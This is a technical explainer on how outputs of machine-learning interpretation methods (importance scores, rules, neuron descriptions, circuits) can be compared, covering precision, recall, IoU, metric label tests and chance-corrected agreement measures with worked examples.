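# Comparing model interpretation methods, and explaining why rules were left out

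## What do interpretation methods produce, and what can be compared?

Interpretation methods take a trained machine-learning model and return an explanation of its behaviour. They are needed because a neural network learns its behaviour from labelled examples, rather than following instructions written by an engineer, and the resulting model consists of many numerical parameters that no one can read directly. Lenders and hospitals that use these models want to know why an application was refused or a scan was flagged, and developers want to find a model's errors before its users do.

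There are now many interpretation methods, and they produce different kinds of output. Some return numbers, some return sentences, and some return a diagram of the network's parts. Anyone asking which of two explanations is better, or whether they are equivalent, must first decide what to compare.

### Four kinds of output

Importance scores give each input feature a number for one particular prediction. A feature is one item of information the model receives, such as an applicant's salary or a word in a review. LIME and SHAP, two popular methods, both vary the input and record how the model's output changes. LIME then fits a linear formula to the results and returns its coefficients. SHAP returns Shapley values, a concept from game theory used here to divide the predicted probability among the features. In a loan decision, a positive score for a past bankruptcy would mean the bankruptcy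 pushed the output towards refusal.

An if-then rule gives conditions under which a model produces a certain output, and it covers the inputs that meet those conditions. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) took a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative and explained its output for "This movie is not bad" with a rule: if "not" and "bad" both occur, the prediction is positive. To test such a rule, their method keeps the two words, randomly replaces other words with similar ones of the same grammatical type, and estimates how often the prediction stays the same, which they required to be at least 95%. For a model of loan defaults, one of their rules was that a FICO score (an American credit rating) of 649 or less gives "bad loan". A rule has an advantage over an importance score because it specifies which inputs it covers. For example, LIME gave "not" a positive weight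 in one review, and a reader who applied that weight to a sentence with "not good" would predict the wrong output.

A single rule seldom accounts for much, so methods often return a rule combination, which is several rules joined by OR, AND or AND NOT. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) extracted rules of the form "[Canadian city] ... speaks → English" from the small language model GPT-2 and joined them with OR. They found that around 100 such rules give a good description of a majority of the features they studied.

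Logical descriptions of a unit use the same connectives to describe something inside a neural network. A unit is a part of the network with a single output number, such as a neuron. Mu and Andreas, in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied units in a network that recognises scenes. They ran it on images in which people had marked every pixel with concepts such as "water" or "blue", kept the pixels where a unit's output was in its top 0.5%, and searched for the formula whose pixels overlapped most with those. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap for unit 483 was 0.14 for "water", 0.15 for "water OR river", and 0.16 for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". (Another figure in the paper gives 0.13 for the last formula.) Allowing up to ten concepts in a formula instead of one raised the average over all units from 0.059 to 0.099, but the formulas still left out most of what the units respond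 to.

Circuits are subsets of a network's parts that researchers say carry out a task. The standard example, again in GPT-2 small, comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Given "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary". It gets about 99% of such sentences right, according to *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024). The circuit for this task consists of 26 attention heads, the components that move information between word positions. It is judged on whether it does the task as well as the whole model, contains every part the model uses for the task, and contains no irrelevant parts.

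### Model, true answer, other explanation

An explanation's score always depends on the reference it is scored against. Researchers use three kinds of reference, often without distinguishing them.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does. For a rule, researchers can check whether the model gives the stated output on the inputs the rule covers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as faithful if the model's performance is preserved when everything outside the circuit is disabled. Many writers require more than matching outputs. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines faithfulness as accuracy about the model's "true reasoning process", and distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. This stricter standard is hard to test because, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with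 Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, no one can observe the reasoning process directly. Researchers therefore rely on proxies, and the results can change with the task and the model. Comparing a rule's outputs with the model's establishes only the weaker kind of faithfulness, since a rule that matches on every input may still describe a process the model does not use.

A circuit's score depends on which inputs the test includes. In one experiment in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit found on Mary-and-John sentences with the names in one order scored 0.87 on sentences with that order and 0.54 on sentences with the order reversed.

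Another reference is a known true answer, which can concern either the model or the task. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that responds only to dogs and cats. "Pet" is then the right description by construction, and a measure that fails to prefer it is a bad measure. More often the known answer concerns the task. In HateExplain, a collection of texts that *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes, annotators highlighted the words that justified their own decisions, and those highlights can serve as "ground-truth" explanations. But they record people's reasons. A model might reach the same label from other words, and an explanation that faithfully reported those words would score badly. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a warning against confusing people's reasons with the model's. Krishna, Han and colleagues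 (2022) observe in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that the true importance of each feature is unknown for most models in actual use.

Agreement is how similar two explanations of the same model are, whether or not either is faithful. Of the 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One recalled a loan denial where one explanation gave bankruptcy a positive contribution and another gave it a negative one. High agreement does not prove faithfulness, since two methods can make the same mistake. High agreement can also result from how the model was trained. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods one of the training goals.

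The label researchers give a reference can hide which kind of comparison they have made. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) tests an automatically found circuit for the Mary-and-John task by measuring the gap between the model's raw scores for the two names. The average gap is 3.55 for the full model, which makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and 3.62 for the circuit. This is a slightly awkward test of faithfulness, because a circuit that outperforms the model also departs from it. The paper then compares its circuit with the one from *Interpretability in the Wild*, which it calls the "ground-truth" circuit. But researchers found that earlier circuit by hand, using another interpretation method, so a match shows only that the two methods agree.

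Explanations of different kinds are also hard to compare because one must first be converted into the other. Even two sets of importance scores may not be on the same scale, and 24 of the 25 data scientists considered the raw values from different methods not directly comparable. A rule has no importance scores, so *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) gives each feature a score of 1 minus the share of the data that falls within the rule's range for it. If 30% of applicants had a FICO score of 649 or less, the rule above would give that feature an importance of 0.7. This conversion is reasonable, but others are possible, and any disagreement with LIME may come from the conversion.

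### Precision, recall and IoU

Rules and logical descriptions avoid this problem because each one picks out a set of inputs (or pixels, which work the same way). If the reference also labels each input yes or no, every input falls into one of four groups, depending on whether the rule or description picks it out and how the reference labels it.

| | Reference is yes | Reference is no |
|---|---|---|
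| Explanation covers the input | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Explanation does not cover it | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | of the inputs the explanation covers, the share on which the reference is yes |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | of the inputs on which the reference is yes, the share the explanation covers |
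| Coverage | (TP + FP) / all inputs | the share of all inputs that the explanation covers |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | the harmonic mean of precision and recall |
| IoU | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | inputs in both sets divided by inputs in either |

Intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index, is the score used in the figures for unit 483. Of all the pixels where the unit responded strongly or the formula held, both were true at 16%.

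"Coverage" and "precision" are not used consistently. *Rule Learning in a Nutshell* (Fürnkranz, 2012) uses "coverage" in one place for the proportion of all examples that a rule covers, and in another for the number of positive examples it covers, which is the numerator of recall. The formula for precision is the same in both sources, but Ribeiro and colleagues compare the rule with the model's output, so precision measures faithfulness to the model, while Fürnkranz compares it with the class labels in the data, so a rule can score perfectly without any model being involved.

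Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026) illustrate these counts in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*. Their rules use conditions on neuron activations to predict whether an image has some visible feature, and the predictions are compared with image labels. Out of 7,203 images, 4,000 have the feature. One rule covers 2,900 of those and 31 others, for a precision of 98.94% and a recall of 72.5%. Another covers 1,100 images with the feature and 221 without, for a precision of 83.27% and a recall of 27.5%. Both rules come from a single decision tree, whose branches never overlap, so no image meets the conditions of both. Combining the rules with OR therefore adds their counts, giving 4,000 true positives and 252 false positives, for a recall of 100% and a precision of about 94%. Formica and colleagues prove that recalls always add for rules from one tree. Recalls don't add when rules overlap,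 because an input that two rules cover counts only once.

F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank explanations in the same order against a given reference. F1, IoU, precision and recall do not depend on the number of true negatives. Adding a thousand inputs that the explanation does not cover and for which the reference is "no" would lower the coverage but leave all four unchanged. Swapping the explanation and the reference turns false positives into false negatives and vice versa. This swaps precision and recall but does not change F1 or IoU, so IoU can compare two explanations without treating one as the standard.

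### Twelve inputs and four rules

Suppose a model accepts only twelve inputs, numbered 1 to 12, and outputs yes on 1 to 6 and no on the rest. The reference is the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. An interpretation method has a candidate pool, which is the list of all the rules its search may consider. Here the pool contains four rules, and each predicts yes on the inputs it covers.

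| Rule | Covers | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | Coverage | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4/6 | 4/12 | 0.80 | 4/6 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3/6 | 3/12 | 0.67 | 3/6 |
| C | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3/4 | 3/6 | 4/12 | 0.60 | 3/7 |
| D | 1, 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/12 | 0.25 | 1/7 |

Rule C, for instance, covers inputs 4, 5, 6 and 7. The model outputs yes on all of these except 7, so the rule's precision is 3/4. The rule does not cover inputs 1, 2 and 3, where the model also outputs yes, so its recall is 3/6. Seven inputs belong to the rule, the model's yes-set or both, and three belong to both, so its IoU is 3/7.

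An explanation is either one rule or two rules joined by OR, which together cover every input that either rule covers. This gives ten possible explanations, four single rules and six pairs. A is the best single rule because it ties with B on precision and beats every other rule on recall, F1 and IoU.

Suppose one method returns "A OR B" and another returns "B OR C". The first explanation covers inputs 1 to 5, and the second covers inputs 1 to 7. They share rule B and most of their inputs, but the first misses an input on which the model outputs yes, and the second includes one on which it outputs no. One question is how close the two explanations are to each other, and whether another measure would give a different answer. The other is why the search left out A, since "B OR C" is the best pair by IoU, at 6/7, even though A comes first in the table.

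## Why do precision and recall not show how well an explanation fits the model?

Precision falls when an explanation covers inputs it should leave out, and recall falls when it leaves out inputs it should cover. An explanation can therefore score perfectly on one and still be badly wrong.

Oikarinen and colleagues show both problems with their imaginary unit for which "pet" is the correct description. Their test set has six images, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit responds to the dogs and the cat. They score four descriptions of the unit:

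| Description | Images it covers | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because it covers all three images that activate the unit, even though it also covers the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which do not. "Dog" has perfect precision because the unit responds to both dogs, even though it misses the cat. "Pet" ties with "animal" on recall and with "dog" and "cat" on precision, so a researcher using either measure alone could not single it out. Only IoU ranks "pet" above all the others.

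Both mistakes are common with real units. Many units respond to several unrelated things, so a description that names only one of them is too narrow. Other units respond to a concept only in a certain context. If a unit responds only to birds in flight, for example, the description "bird" is too broad.

### A score from two lists

Oikarinen and colleagues found that nearly all evaluations of unit descriptions, though they look very different, start from the same two lists. One list records how strongly the unit responds to each input in a test set, and the other records whether the concept in the description is present in each input. A metric is a formula that turns the two lists into a score. The concept labels may come from annotators, crowd workers, another model, or the prompts given to an image generator. Each entry may correspond to a whole image, a pixel or a word. Oikarinen and colleagues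 fitted 19 earlier studies into this framework and compared 18 metrics. Precision, recall and IoU need yes-or-no values, so researchers count some top share of the unit's responses as "yes" and the rest as "no".

The framework shows what the most common kind of human evaluation measures. Researchers pick the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, show them to people, and ask whether the description fits. The result is the number of top inputs that contain the concept, divided by the number of top inputs. That is TP / (TP + FN), or recall. The raters never see an input outside the top group, so they would approve "animal" as readily as "pet". (Some researchers have called this ratio precision, because they treat the unit as a classifier for the concept, which swaps the two terms.)

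The top inputs also account for very little of a unit's effect on the model. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports switching off the units of ResNet-50, an image classifier, one at a time and measuring the effect on its performance. Of about 50,000 inputs, the 15 that activated a unit most strongly accounted for an average of 0.258% of its effect, and the top 100 accounted for about 1.5%.

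### The two label tests

The pets example suggests a general way to test a metric. If a description is correct, making it narrower or broader should lower its score. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests that change the concept labels but not the unit's responses.

The Missing Labels Test starts with the labels of the correct concept and deletes each positive label with a probability of one half. The remaining labels represent a concept that is too specific, like "dog" for the pets unit. The Extra Labels Test keeps all the positive labels and adds new ones to randomly chosen inputs until there are about twice as many. These labels represent a concept that is too general, like "animal".

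They then compute the metric before and after the change. Scores run from 0 to 1, and any fall of more than 0.001 counts equally as a decrease. A metric's result is the share of units on which its score decreased, and the metric passes if this share is above 90% in both tests.

They ran the tests in eight settings, covering image classifiers, a model that recognises features of birds, and two sizes of GPT-2. They also simulated ideal units that respond exactly when a concept is present, and a metric had to pass on these too. The averages over the eight real settings include the following:

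| Metric | Missing Labels Test | Extra Labels Test | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.66% | 0.00% | no |
| Precision | 45.73% | 99.81% | no |
| F1 | 93.68% | 99.82% | yes |
| IoU | 93.62% | 99.81% | yes |
| Accuracy | 23.79% | 70.37% | no |
| AUC | 94.96% | 59.18% | no |
| Correlation | 99.41% | 99.92% | yes |

Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which the two lists match. AUC is the probability that a random input which activates the unit has a higher concept score than a random input which does not, with ties counting as half. Correlation is the Pearson coefficient between the two lists.

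Recall never decreases in the Extra Labels Test, because an added label can only turn a missed input into a covered one. The Missing Labels Test deletes labels at random, which removes true and false positives in the same proportion, so precision stays the same on average and falls on about half the units by chance.

Five of the 18 metrics passed: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC. Cosine similarity is calculated like correlation, but without first subtracting each list's average. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold for "concept present" changes.

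F1 and IoU pass less securely than their averages suggest. On the final layer of a scene classifier, both scored 56.77% in the Missing Labels Test, against 99.14% for correlation. The paper's algebra shows that deleting labels should lower IoU on average, so the low score probably reflects falls of less than 0.001, or chance in which labels the researchers deleted. Two of the settings are also somewhat circular. They used units from hidden layers, and no one knows the correct concept for those units, so the researchers took whichever concept had the highest IoU.

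Random labels do not reflect how real concepts differ. "Animal", for example, adds bears and monkeys to "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on one image classifier with real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. Some figures changed a good deal (AUC rose from 17% to 52% in the Extra Labels Test), but no metric crossed the 90% mark in either direction.

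### Rare concepts and biased samples

Most of the failures occur because the concept is rare. Suppose an ideal unit's concept is present in a share γ of all inputs. Deleting half of the labels makes the description wrong on γ/2 of the inputs, so accuracy falls by γ/2. Doubling the labels lowers it by γ. A single class in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, makes up about 0.1% of the images, so deleting half of its labels lowers accuracy by only 0.0005, too small a drop to count. IoU falls by one half in both tests, however rare the concept is, because its formula leaves out the true negatives that dominate accuracy.

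The results on bird photographs support this explanation, since every concept was present in at least 5% of the images and many more metrics passed. But researchers cannot assume that concepts will be common. Sparse autoencoders are networks designed to split a model's activity into separate features that are rarely active.

The choice of inputs can also make a good metric unreliable. Labelling every input is expensive, so some researchers use top-and-random sampling, which takes half of the sample from the inputs that activate the unit most and half at random from the whole dataset. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs of each kind. With this sample, correlation decreased on only 60.26% of units in the Extra Labels Test, compared with 99.92% on the full data.

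For an ideal unit, the top 25 inputs all contain the concept, so a wrongly added label can only appear among the 25 random ones. If the concept is present in 10% of inputs, the chance that at least one of the 25 has a wrong label is about 93%, and correlation decreased in 92.8% of simulated cases. If it is present in 1%, the chance is about 22%, and correlation decreased in 22.6% of cases. At 0.1%, correlation decreased in only 2.7%. A sample like this contains almost no evidence that a description is too broad, so correlation ends up close to recall.

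Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, looked for an affordable way to avoid the problem. They estimate that having three people label every image for one description of one unit would cost about $600. A small uniform sample would cost less, but it would probably contain no examples of a rare concept. They therefore sample more often from images that activate the unit and that an inexpensive image-and-text model associates with the concept. Unlike top-and-random sampling, their method then reweights the results to correct for the bias this introduces. It gave similar errors with about 30 times fewer labels.

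Human error is harder to deal with. Their raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If one rater labeled 50,000 images for a concept present in 50 of them, that error rate would produce about 6,500 false positives. The researchers reduced this problem by combining several ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was, and cut the cost of the whole study from $108,000 to $720. Linear Explanations, a method two of the researchers had developed, produced the best descriptions overall.

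### Units with known concepts

The label tests show whether a metric reacts to a worse description, but not whether it would rank the right description first in a long list. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this with units whose concept is known, mostly in the final layer of a classifier, where training assigns each unit a class. They used each metric to score every possible pair of unit and concept. The metric itself gets 1 if it scores every correct pair higher than every incorrect one, and random guessing gets close to 0.

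Averaged over the settings, correlation scored highest at 0.8765, followed by cosine similarity (0.8666), AUPRC (0.8406), F1 and IoU (both 0.8140), precision (0.8039), and recall (0.6722). F1 and IoU always rank pairs in the same order. They probably do worse than correlation because they require yes-or-no values, which discard information about how strongly a unit responds, and because no single threshold suits every unit.

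The scores depend heavily on the list of concepts, so precision being only 0.01 behind IoU here may not mean that the label tests exaggerate its weakness. On one ImageNet classifier, recall scored 0.9989 when the list contained only the 1,000 classes. Almost none of those classes is a broader version of another, so the test could not expose recall's weakness. When the researchers added 400 units for broader categories and put those categories on the list, recall fell to 0.0832, precision to 0.8592, IoU to 0.8759 and correlation to 0.9399.

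A good metric must pass the label tests, but the researchers stress that passing is not sufficient. Cosine similarity, for example, passes the tests, but its score on known concepts fell from 0.8985 to 0.0443 when they added 1 to every activation in the bird model, a change that does not affect what the units detect. (The text of the paper gives 99.07% and 0.93% for the same experiment.) The change did not affect correlation, which they recommend instead.

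Hidden units may also differ from final-layer ones, so the ranking might not hold for them. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) similarly points out that comparison with known labels cannot assess descriptions of units in the second-to-last layer. The framework also covers only which inputs activate a unit, so a description could be perfect in this respect without explaining how the unit affects the model's output.

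The metrics in recent papers differ in how well they meet the tests. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses the correlation between predicted and actual activations on data not used to write the description. *LINE* (2026) uses CoSy, a benchmark that generates images of the concept and compares the unit's response to them with its response to ordinary photographs. CoSy has two scores, the probability that a generated image activates the unit more strongly than an ordinary one and a score based on the difference between the average activations. Oikarinen and colleagues tested versions of both. These versions scored 52.81% and 59.81% in the Missing Labels Test, so they favour descriptions that are too narrow.

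This choice has a reasonable defence. A generated test set labels every ordinary photograph "no", although some will contain the concept by accident. Because the labels are incomplete from the start, a metric that reacted to missing labels would lower the score of a correct description. Oikarinen and colleagues accept this point but still advise against relying on such scores alone. They suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on real ones, then combining the two into F1. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) reports two scores from generated images alongside a correlation, and warns that a unit with a high average activation may also respond strongly to many other prompts.

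### Precision and recall as a pair

Since precision and recall fail in opposite ways, the natural remedy is to report both. This rules out "animal" and "dog", but it often leaves no winner. In the example with twelve inputs, the model outputs yes on inputs 1 to 6. Four of the possible explanations score as follows:

| Explanation | Errors | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
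| A OR B | misses 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.909 | 0.833 |
| B OR C | wrongly covers 7 | 6/7 | 1 | 0.923 | 0.857 |
| A OR C | misses 1, wrongly covers 7 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.833 | 0.714 |
| A OR D | misses 6, wrongly covers 8 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 0.833 | 0.714 |

"A OR B" has better precision and "B OR C" has better recall, so which is better depends on how much each kind of error matters. Each explanation is wrong on one of the twelve inputs, so both have an accuracy of 11/12. F1 and IoU favour "B OR C" because a missed input lowers these scores slightly more than a wrongly covered one does. IoU, for example, is 5/6 with one missed input and 6/7 with one wrongly covered input.

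A different weighting reverses the order. The F-beta score is a version of F1 in which a missed input counts β² times as much as a wrongly covered one:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

With β = 0.5, a miss counts a quarter as much as a false alarm, and "A OR B" scores 0.962 while "B OR C" scores 0.882. The two explanations tie when β² is 5/6, so a mild preference for precision is enough to change which one scores higher. Someone looking for every input that triggers a harmful output would want "B OR C". A loan applicant relying on a rule for approval would be better served by "A OR B", because the model approves everyone who meets it.

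Even if everyone agreed on the weights, the scores would leave some things out. "A OR C" and "A OR D" have the same precision and recall, and therefore the same F1 and IoU, but they have no errors in common. If input 1 stood for a common type of loan application and input 6 for a very unusual one, a lender would care a great deal about which one the explanation missed, but the scores count every input equally. They also don't measure how similar two explanations are, which requires comparing them directly.

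Precision and recall also leave out the number of true negatives. "B OR C" wrongly covers one of the six inputs on which the model outputs no, and its precision and recall would be the same if it wrongly covered one of a thousand such inputs. Ignoring true negatives lets IoU work for rare concepts, but a reader who wants to know how well an explanation excludes inputs needs the full counts.

Reporting several measures can help if readers check how each one is defined. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) reports four measures for each explanation, including "Samples Coverage", which this report would call precision. It is the share of inputs satisfying the explanation for which the unit's activation is in the relevant range.

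### Precision against coverage in rule explainers

Methods that explain single predictions with rules usually settle the trade-off in another way. Anchors, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, sets a minimum precision and then looks for a rule with high coverage. Sharma, Reddy and colleagues (2020), in *MAIRE*, write this goal as an optimisation problem:

maximise coverage, subject to precision ≥ P

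Here P is a number that the user chooses. Coverage includes the inputs that a rule covers wrongly, so it is not the same as recall. The two are linked by a simple formula:

recall = precision × coverage / (share of inputs on which the reference is yes)

If precision is close to 1, a rule with more coverage also has more recall, but if precision is low, a rule can gain coverage by including inputs on which the model gives a different output.

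The choice of P can determine whether a prediction gets an explanation. Suppose a method must explain each input with a single rule from A to D that covers it. With P at 95%, rule B explains input 1 and rule A explains inputs 2 to 5. No rule explains input 6, because only rule C covers it and C's precision is 75%. Lowering P to 75% would allow rule C, but C wrongly implies that the model outputs yes on input 7.

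In one example from Sharma and colleagues, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their rule predicts a lower income for people aged 18 to 43 whose education ended with high school and whose capital losses are below about $1,291. It has a precision of 0.95 and covers 35% of the data. Their method chooses the limits of each range directly. With Anchors, someone must first divide numbers such as age into bands, and badly placed bands can lower a rule's precision or coverage.

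Joining rules with OR can raise recall substantially with little loss of precision. Formica and colleagues started with rules that had an average precision of 99.63% on images of handwritten digits, but an average recall of only 60.3%. When they joined up to ten rules for each feature, recall on new images rose by about 26 points, and precision fell by less than one point. On images of lymphoma tissue, recall rose by about 31 points, and precision again fell by less than one point.

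However, rules that each have high precision can still contradict one another. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) report in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* that Anchors can produce two rules that cover some of the same inputs and predict different outputs for them. On each shared input, at least one rule must be wrong, but both can still have a precision of 95% as long as those inputs are a small part of what each rule covers.

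## How can agreement between two methods be measured when neither is known to be right?

Precision and recall need a reference, and someone comparing two explanations of the same prediction often has none. Either explanation can serve as the reference, but the choice is arbitrary. In the example with twelve inputs, "A OR B" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 5/7 when scored against "B OR C". If "B OR C" is scored against "A OR B" instead, its precision is 5/7 and its recall is 1.

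When methods produce importance scores, researchers usually compare the top-ranked features from each. If two lists of k features have m in common, precision, recall and F1 are all m/k, because the lists are equally long. The Jaccard index is m / (2k − m), which is lower when the lists only partly overlap.

### Six measures

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists and based their measures on what the interviewees regarded as disagreement. Twenty-one considered the set of top features, usually five to ten, the most critical part of an explanation. Nineteen looked at whether each feature counted for or against the prediction, 18 at the order of the top features, and 16 at the order of particular features, such as whether salary mattered more than credit score.

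Suppose two methods explain one output of a loan model that uses seven features. Each method ranks the features by the size of their scores, and the sign of each score shows whether the feature pushed the output towards approval (+) or refusal (−).

| Rank | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bankruptcy (−) | bankruptcy (+) |
| 2 | salary (+) | credit score (+) |
| 3 | credit score (+) | salary (+) |
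| 4 | debt (−) | debt (−) |
| 5 | savings (+) | age (+) |
| 6 | age (+) | savings (+) |
| 7 | years in job (+) | years in job (+) |

Four of the measures use only the top k features, where k is 5 here. The other two can use any set of features the reader cares about, and here they use all seven.

| Measure | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | share of the top k that both lists contain | 4/5 |
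| Rank agreement | share of the top k that both lists contain at the same rank | 2/5 |
| Sign agreement | share of the top k that both lists contain with the same sign | 3/5 |
| Signed rank agreement | share of the top k that both lists contain with the same rank and sign | 1/5 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's coefficient between the two rankings, from −1 to 1 | 0.93 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | share of all pairs of features that both methods put in the same order | 19/21 |

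Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks and n is the number of features. Here, four of the seven features differ by one rank, so the coefficient is 1 − 24/336, or about 0.93. The same two explanations agree almost perfectly by one measure and hardly at all by another, though none of the six measures is wrong. An applicant who wants to know whether the bankruptcy hurt their application would care most about whether the signs agree.

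### How often methods disagreed

Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to eight models trained on four datasets. Two were LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works with any model. The other four use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes. "Gradient" gives this rate directly, and SmoothGrad averages it over slightly altered copies of the input. Gradient×Input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as an all-zero input, to the actual input.

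One dataset described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features, and the models predicted whether COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, had rated each defendant likely to reoffend. For the neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on multiple defendants. Gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly with each other. On news articles, where each word was a feature and k was 11, most pairs had a rank agreement below 0.1.

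Agreement on images was mixed. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of each image, had a feature agreement of 0.95. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

In a separate study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations from the COMPAS network and judged that the two mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. When asked which they would rely on, they picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it and Gradient×Input in 7.0%. Many of their reasons had little to do with the prediction. A third cited a method's theory or how recent its paper was, 32% said that one explanation fitted their intuition, and 23% said that LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tabular data.

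The study's most quoted figure is that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements by arbitrary rules or have no way to resolve them. It comes from only 14 people, those who said they had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

In the earlier *Order in the Court* (2021), Neely, Schouten and colleagues compared six kinds of explanation for language models and found that in most cases none of them agreed. They concluded that rank correlation does not measure an explanation's quality. The lasting contribution of Krishna and colleagues was a set of reusable definitions, and later work often uses close variants of them. *MCIR* (2026), for example, reports 1 minus the Jaccard index of two top-k lists, along with a distance based on Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of features that two rankings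 put in the same or opposite order.

### Agreement by chance

If two methods each picked five of seven features at random, their feature agreement would be 4/5 or more in over half of all cases. Each list leaves out only two features, so any two lists share at least three of five. Random lists share exactly three features 10 times out of 21, four features 10 times, and all five once. The average agreement is 5/7, because each feature on one list has a 5/7 chance of being on the other. In general, two random choices of k features from n share k/n of them on average.

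The six measures also have different chance levels. If both methods ranked the features at random and tossed a coin for each sign, the expected scores would be those in the third column below. The last column uses a standard correction:

corrected score = (score − chance level) / (1 − chance level)

| Measure | Score in the loan example | Chance level | Chance level for k = 5, n = 7 | Corrected score |
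|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.80 | k/n | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Rank agreement | 0.40 | 1/n | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| Sign agreement | 0.60 | k/2n | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.20 | 1/2n | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Rank correlation | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.90 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.81 |

Feature agreement is twice rank agreement before correcting for chance and equal to it afterwards. The correction matters for the COMPAS results, which used k = 5 and seven features. Krishna and colleagues found somewhat higher values for feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement than for the other measures, but these two also have the highest chance levels.

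They also found lower rank agreement on a German credit dataset with 20 features than on COMPAS, and suggested that more features allow more possible rankings. The agreement expected by chance does fall, from 1/7 on COMPAS to 1/20 on the credit dataset. On the news articles, 11 words were about a quarter of an average text, so random rankings would have a rank agreement of only about 0.02. Values just under 0.1 are low, but still several times the chance level.

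Cohen's kappa is the best-known correction of this kind. Researchers developed it for pairs of people who sort the same items into categories, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept their own label frequencies but assigned the labels independently. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 when the raters agree only as often as expected by chance.

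We can apply kappa to the loan example by treating each method as a rater that labels every feature "top five" or "not top five". The methods agree on four features in the top five and one outside it, so p_o is 5/7. The expected agreement is (5/7)² + (2/7)² = 29/49. Kappa is then 0.30, the same as the corrected feature agreement. The two are always equal when both lists have the same length.

Kappa can mislead when nearly every item gets the same label. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, but kappa was reported as 0.00 for both. Expected chance agreement was so high that it left almost no room for agreement beyond chance. If every label is identical, the formula gives 0/0 and kappa is strictly undefined. *ragR* (2026) therefore also reports Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement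 shrinks as one label becomes dominant. Top-k lists can't give every feature the same label as long as k is smaller than n, because each method must then leave some features out.

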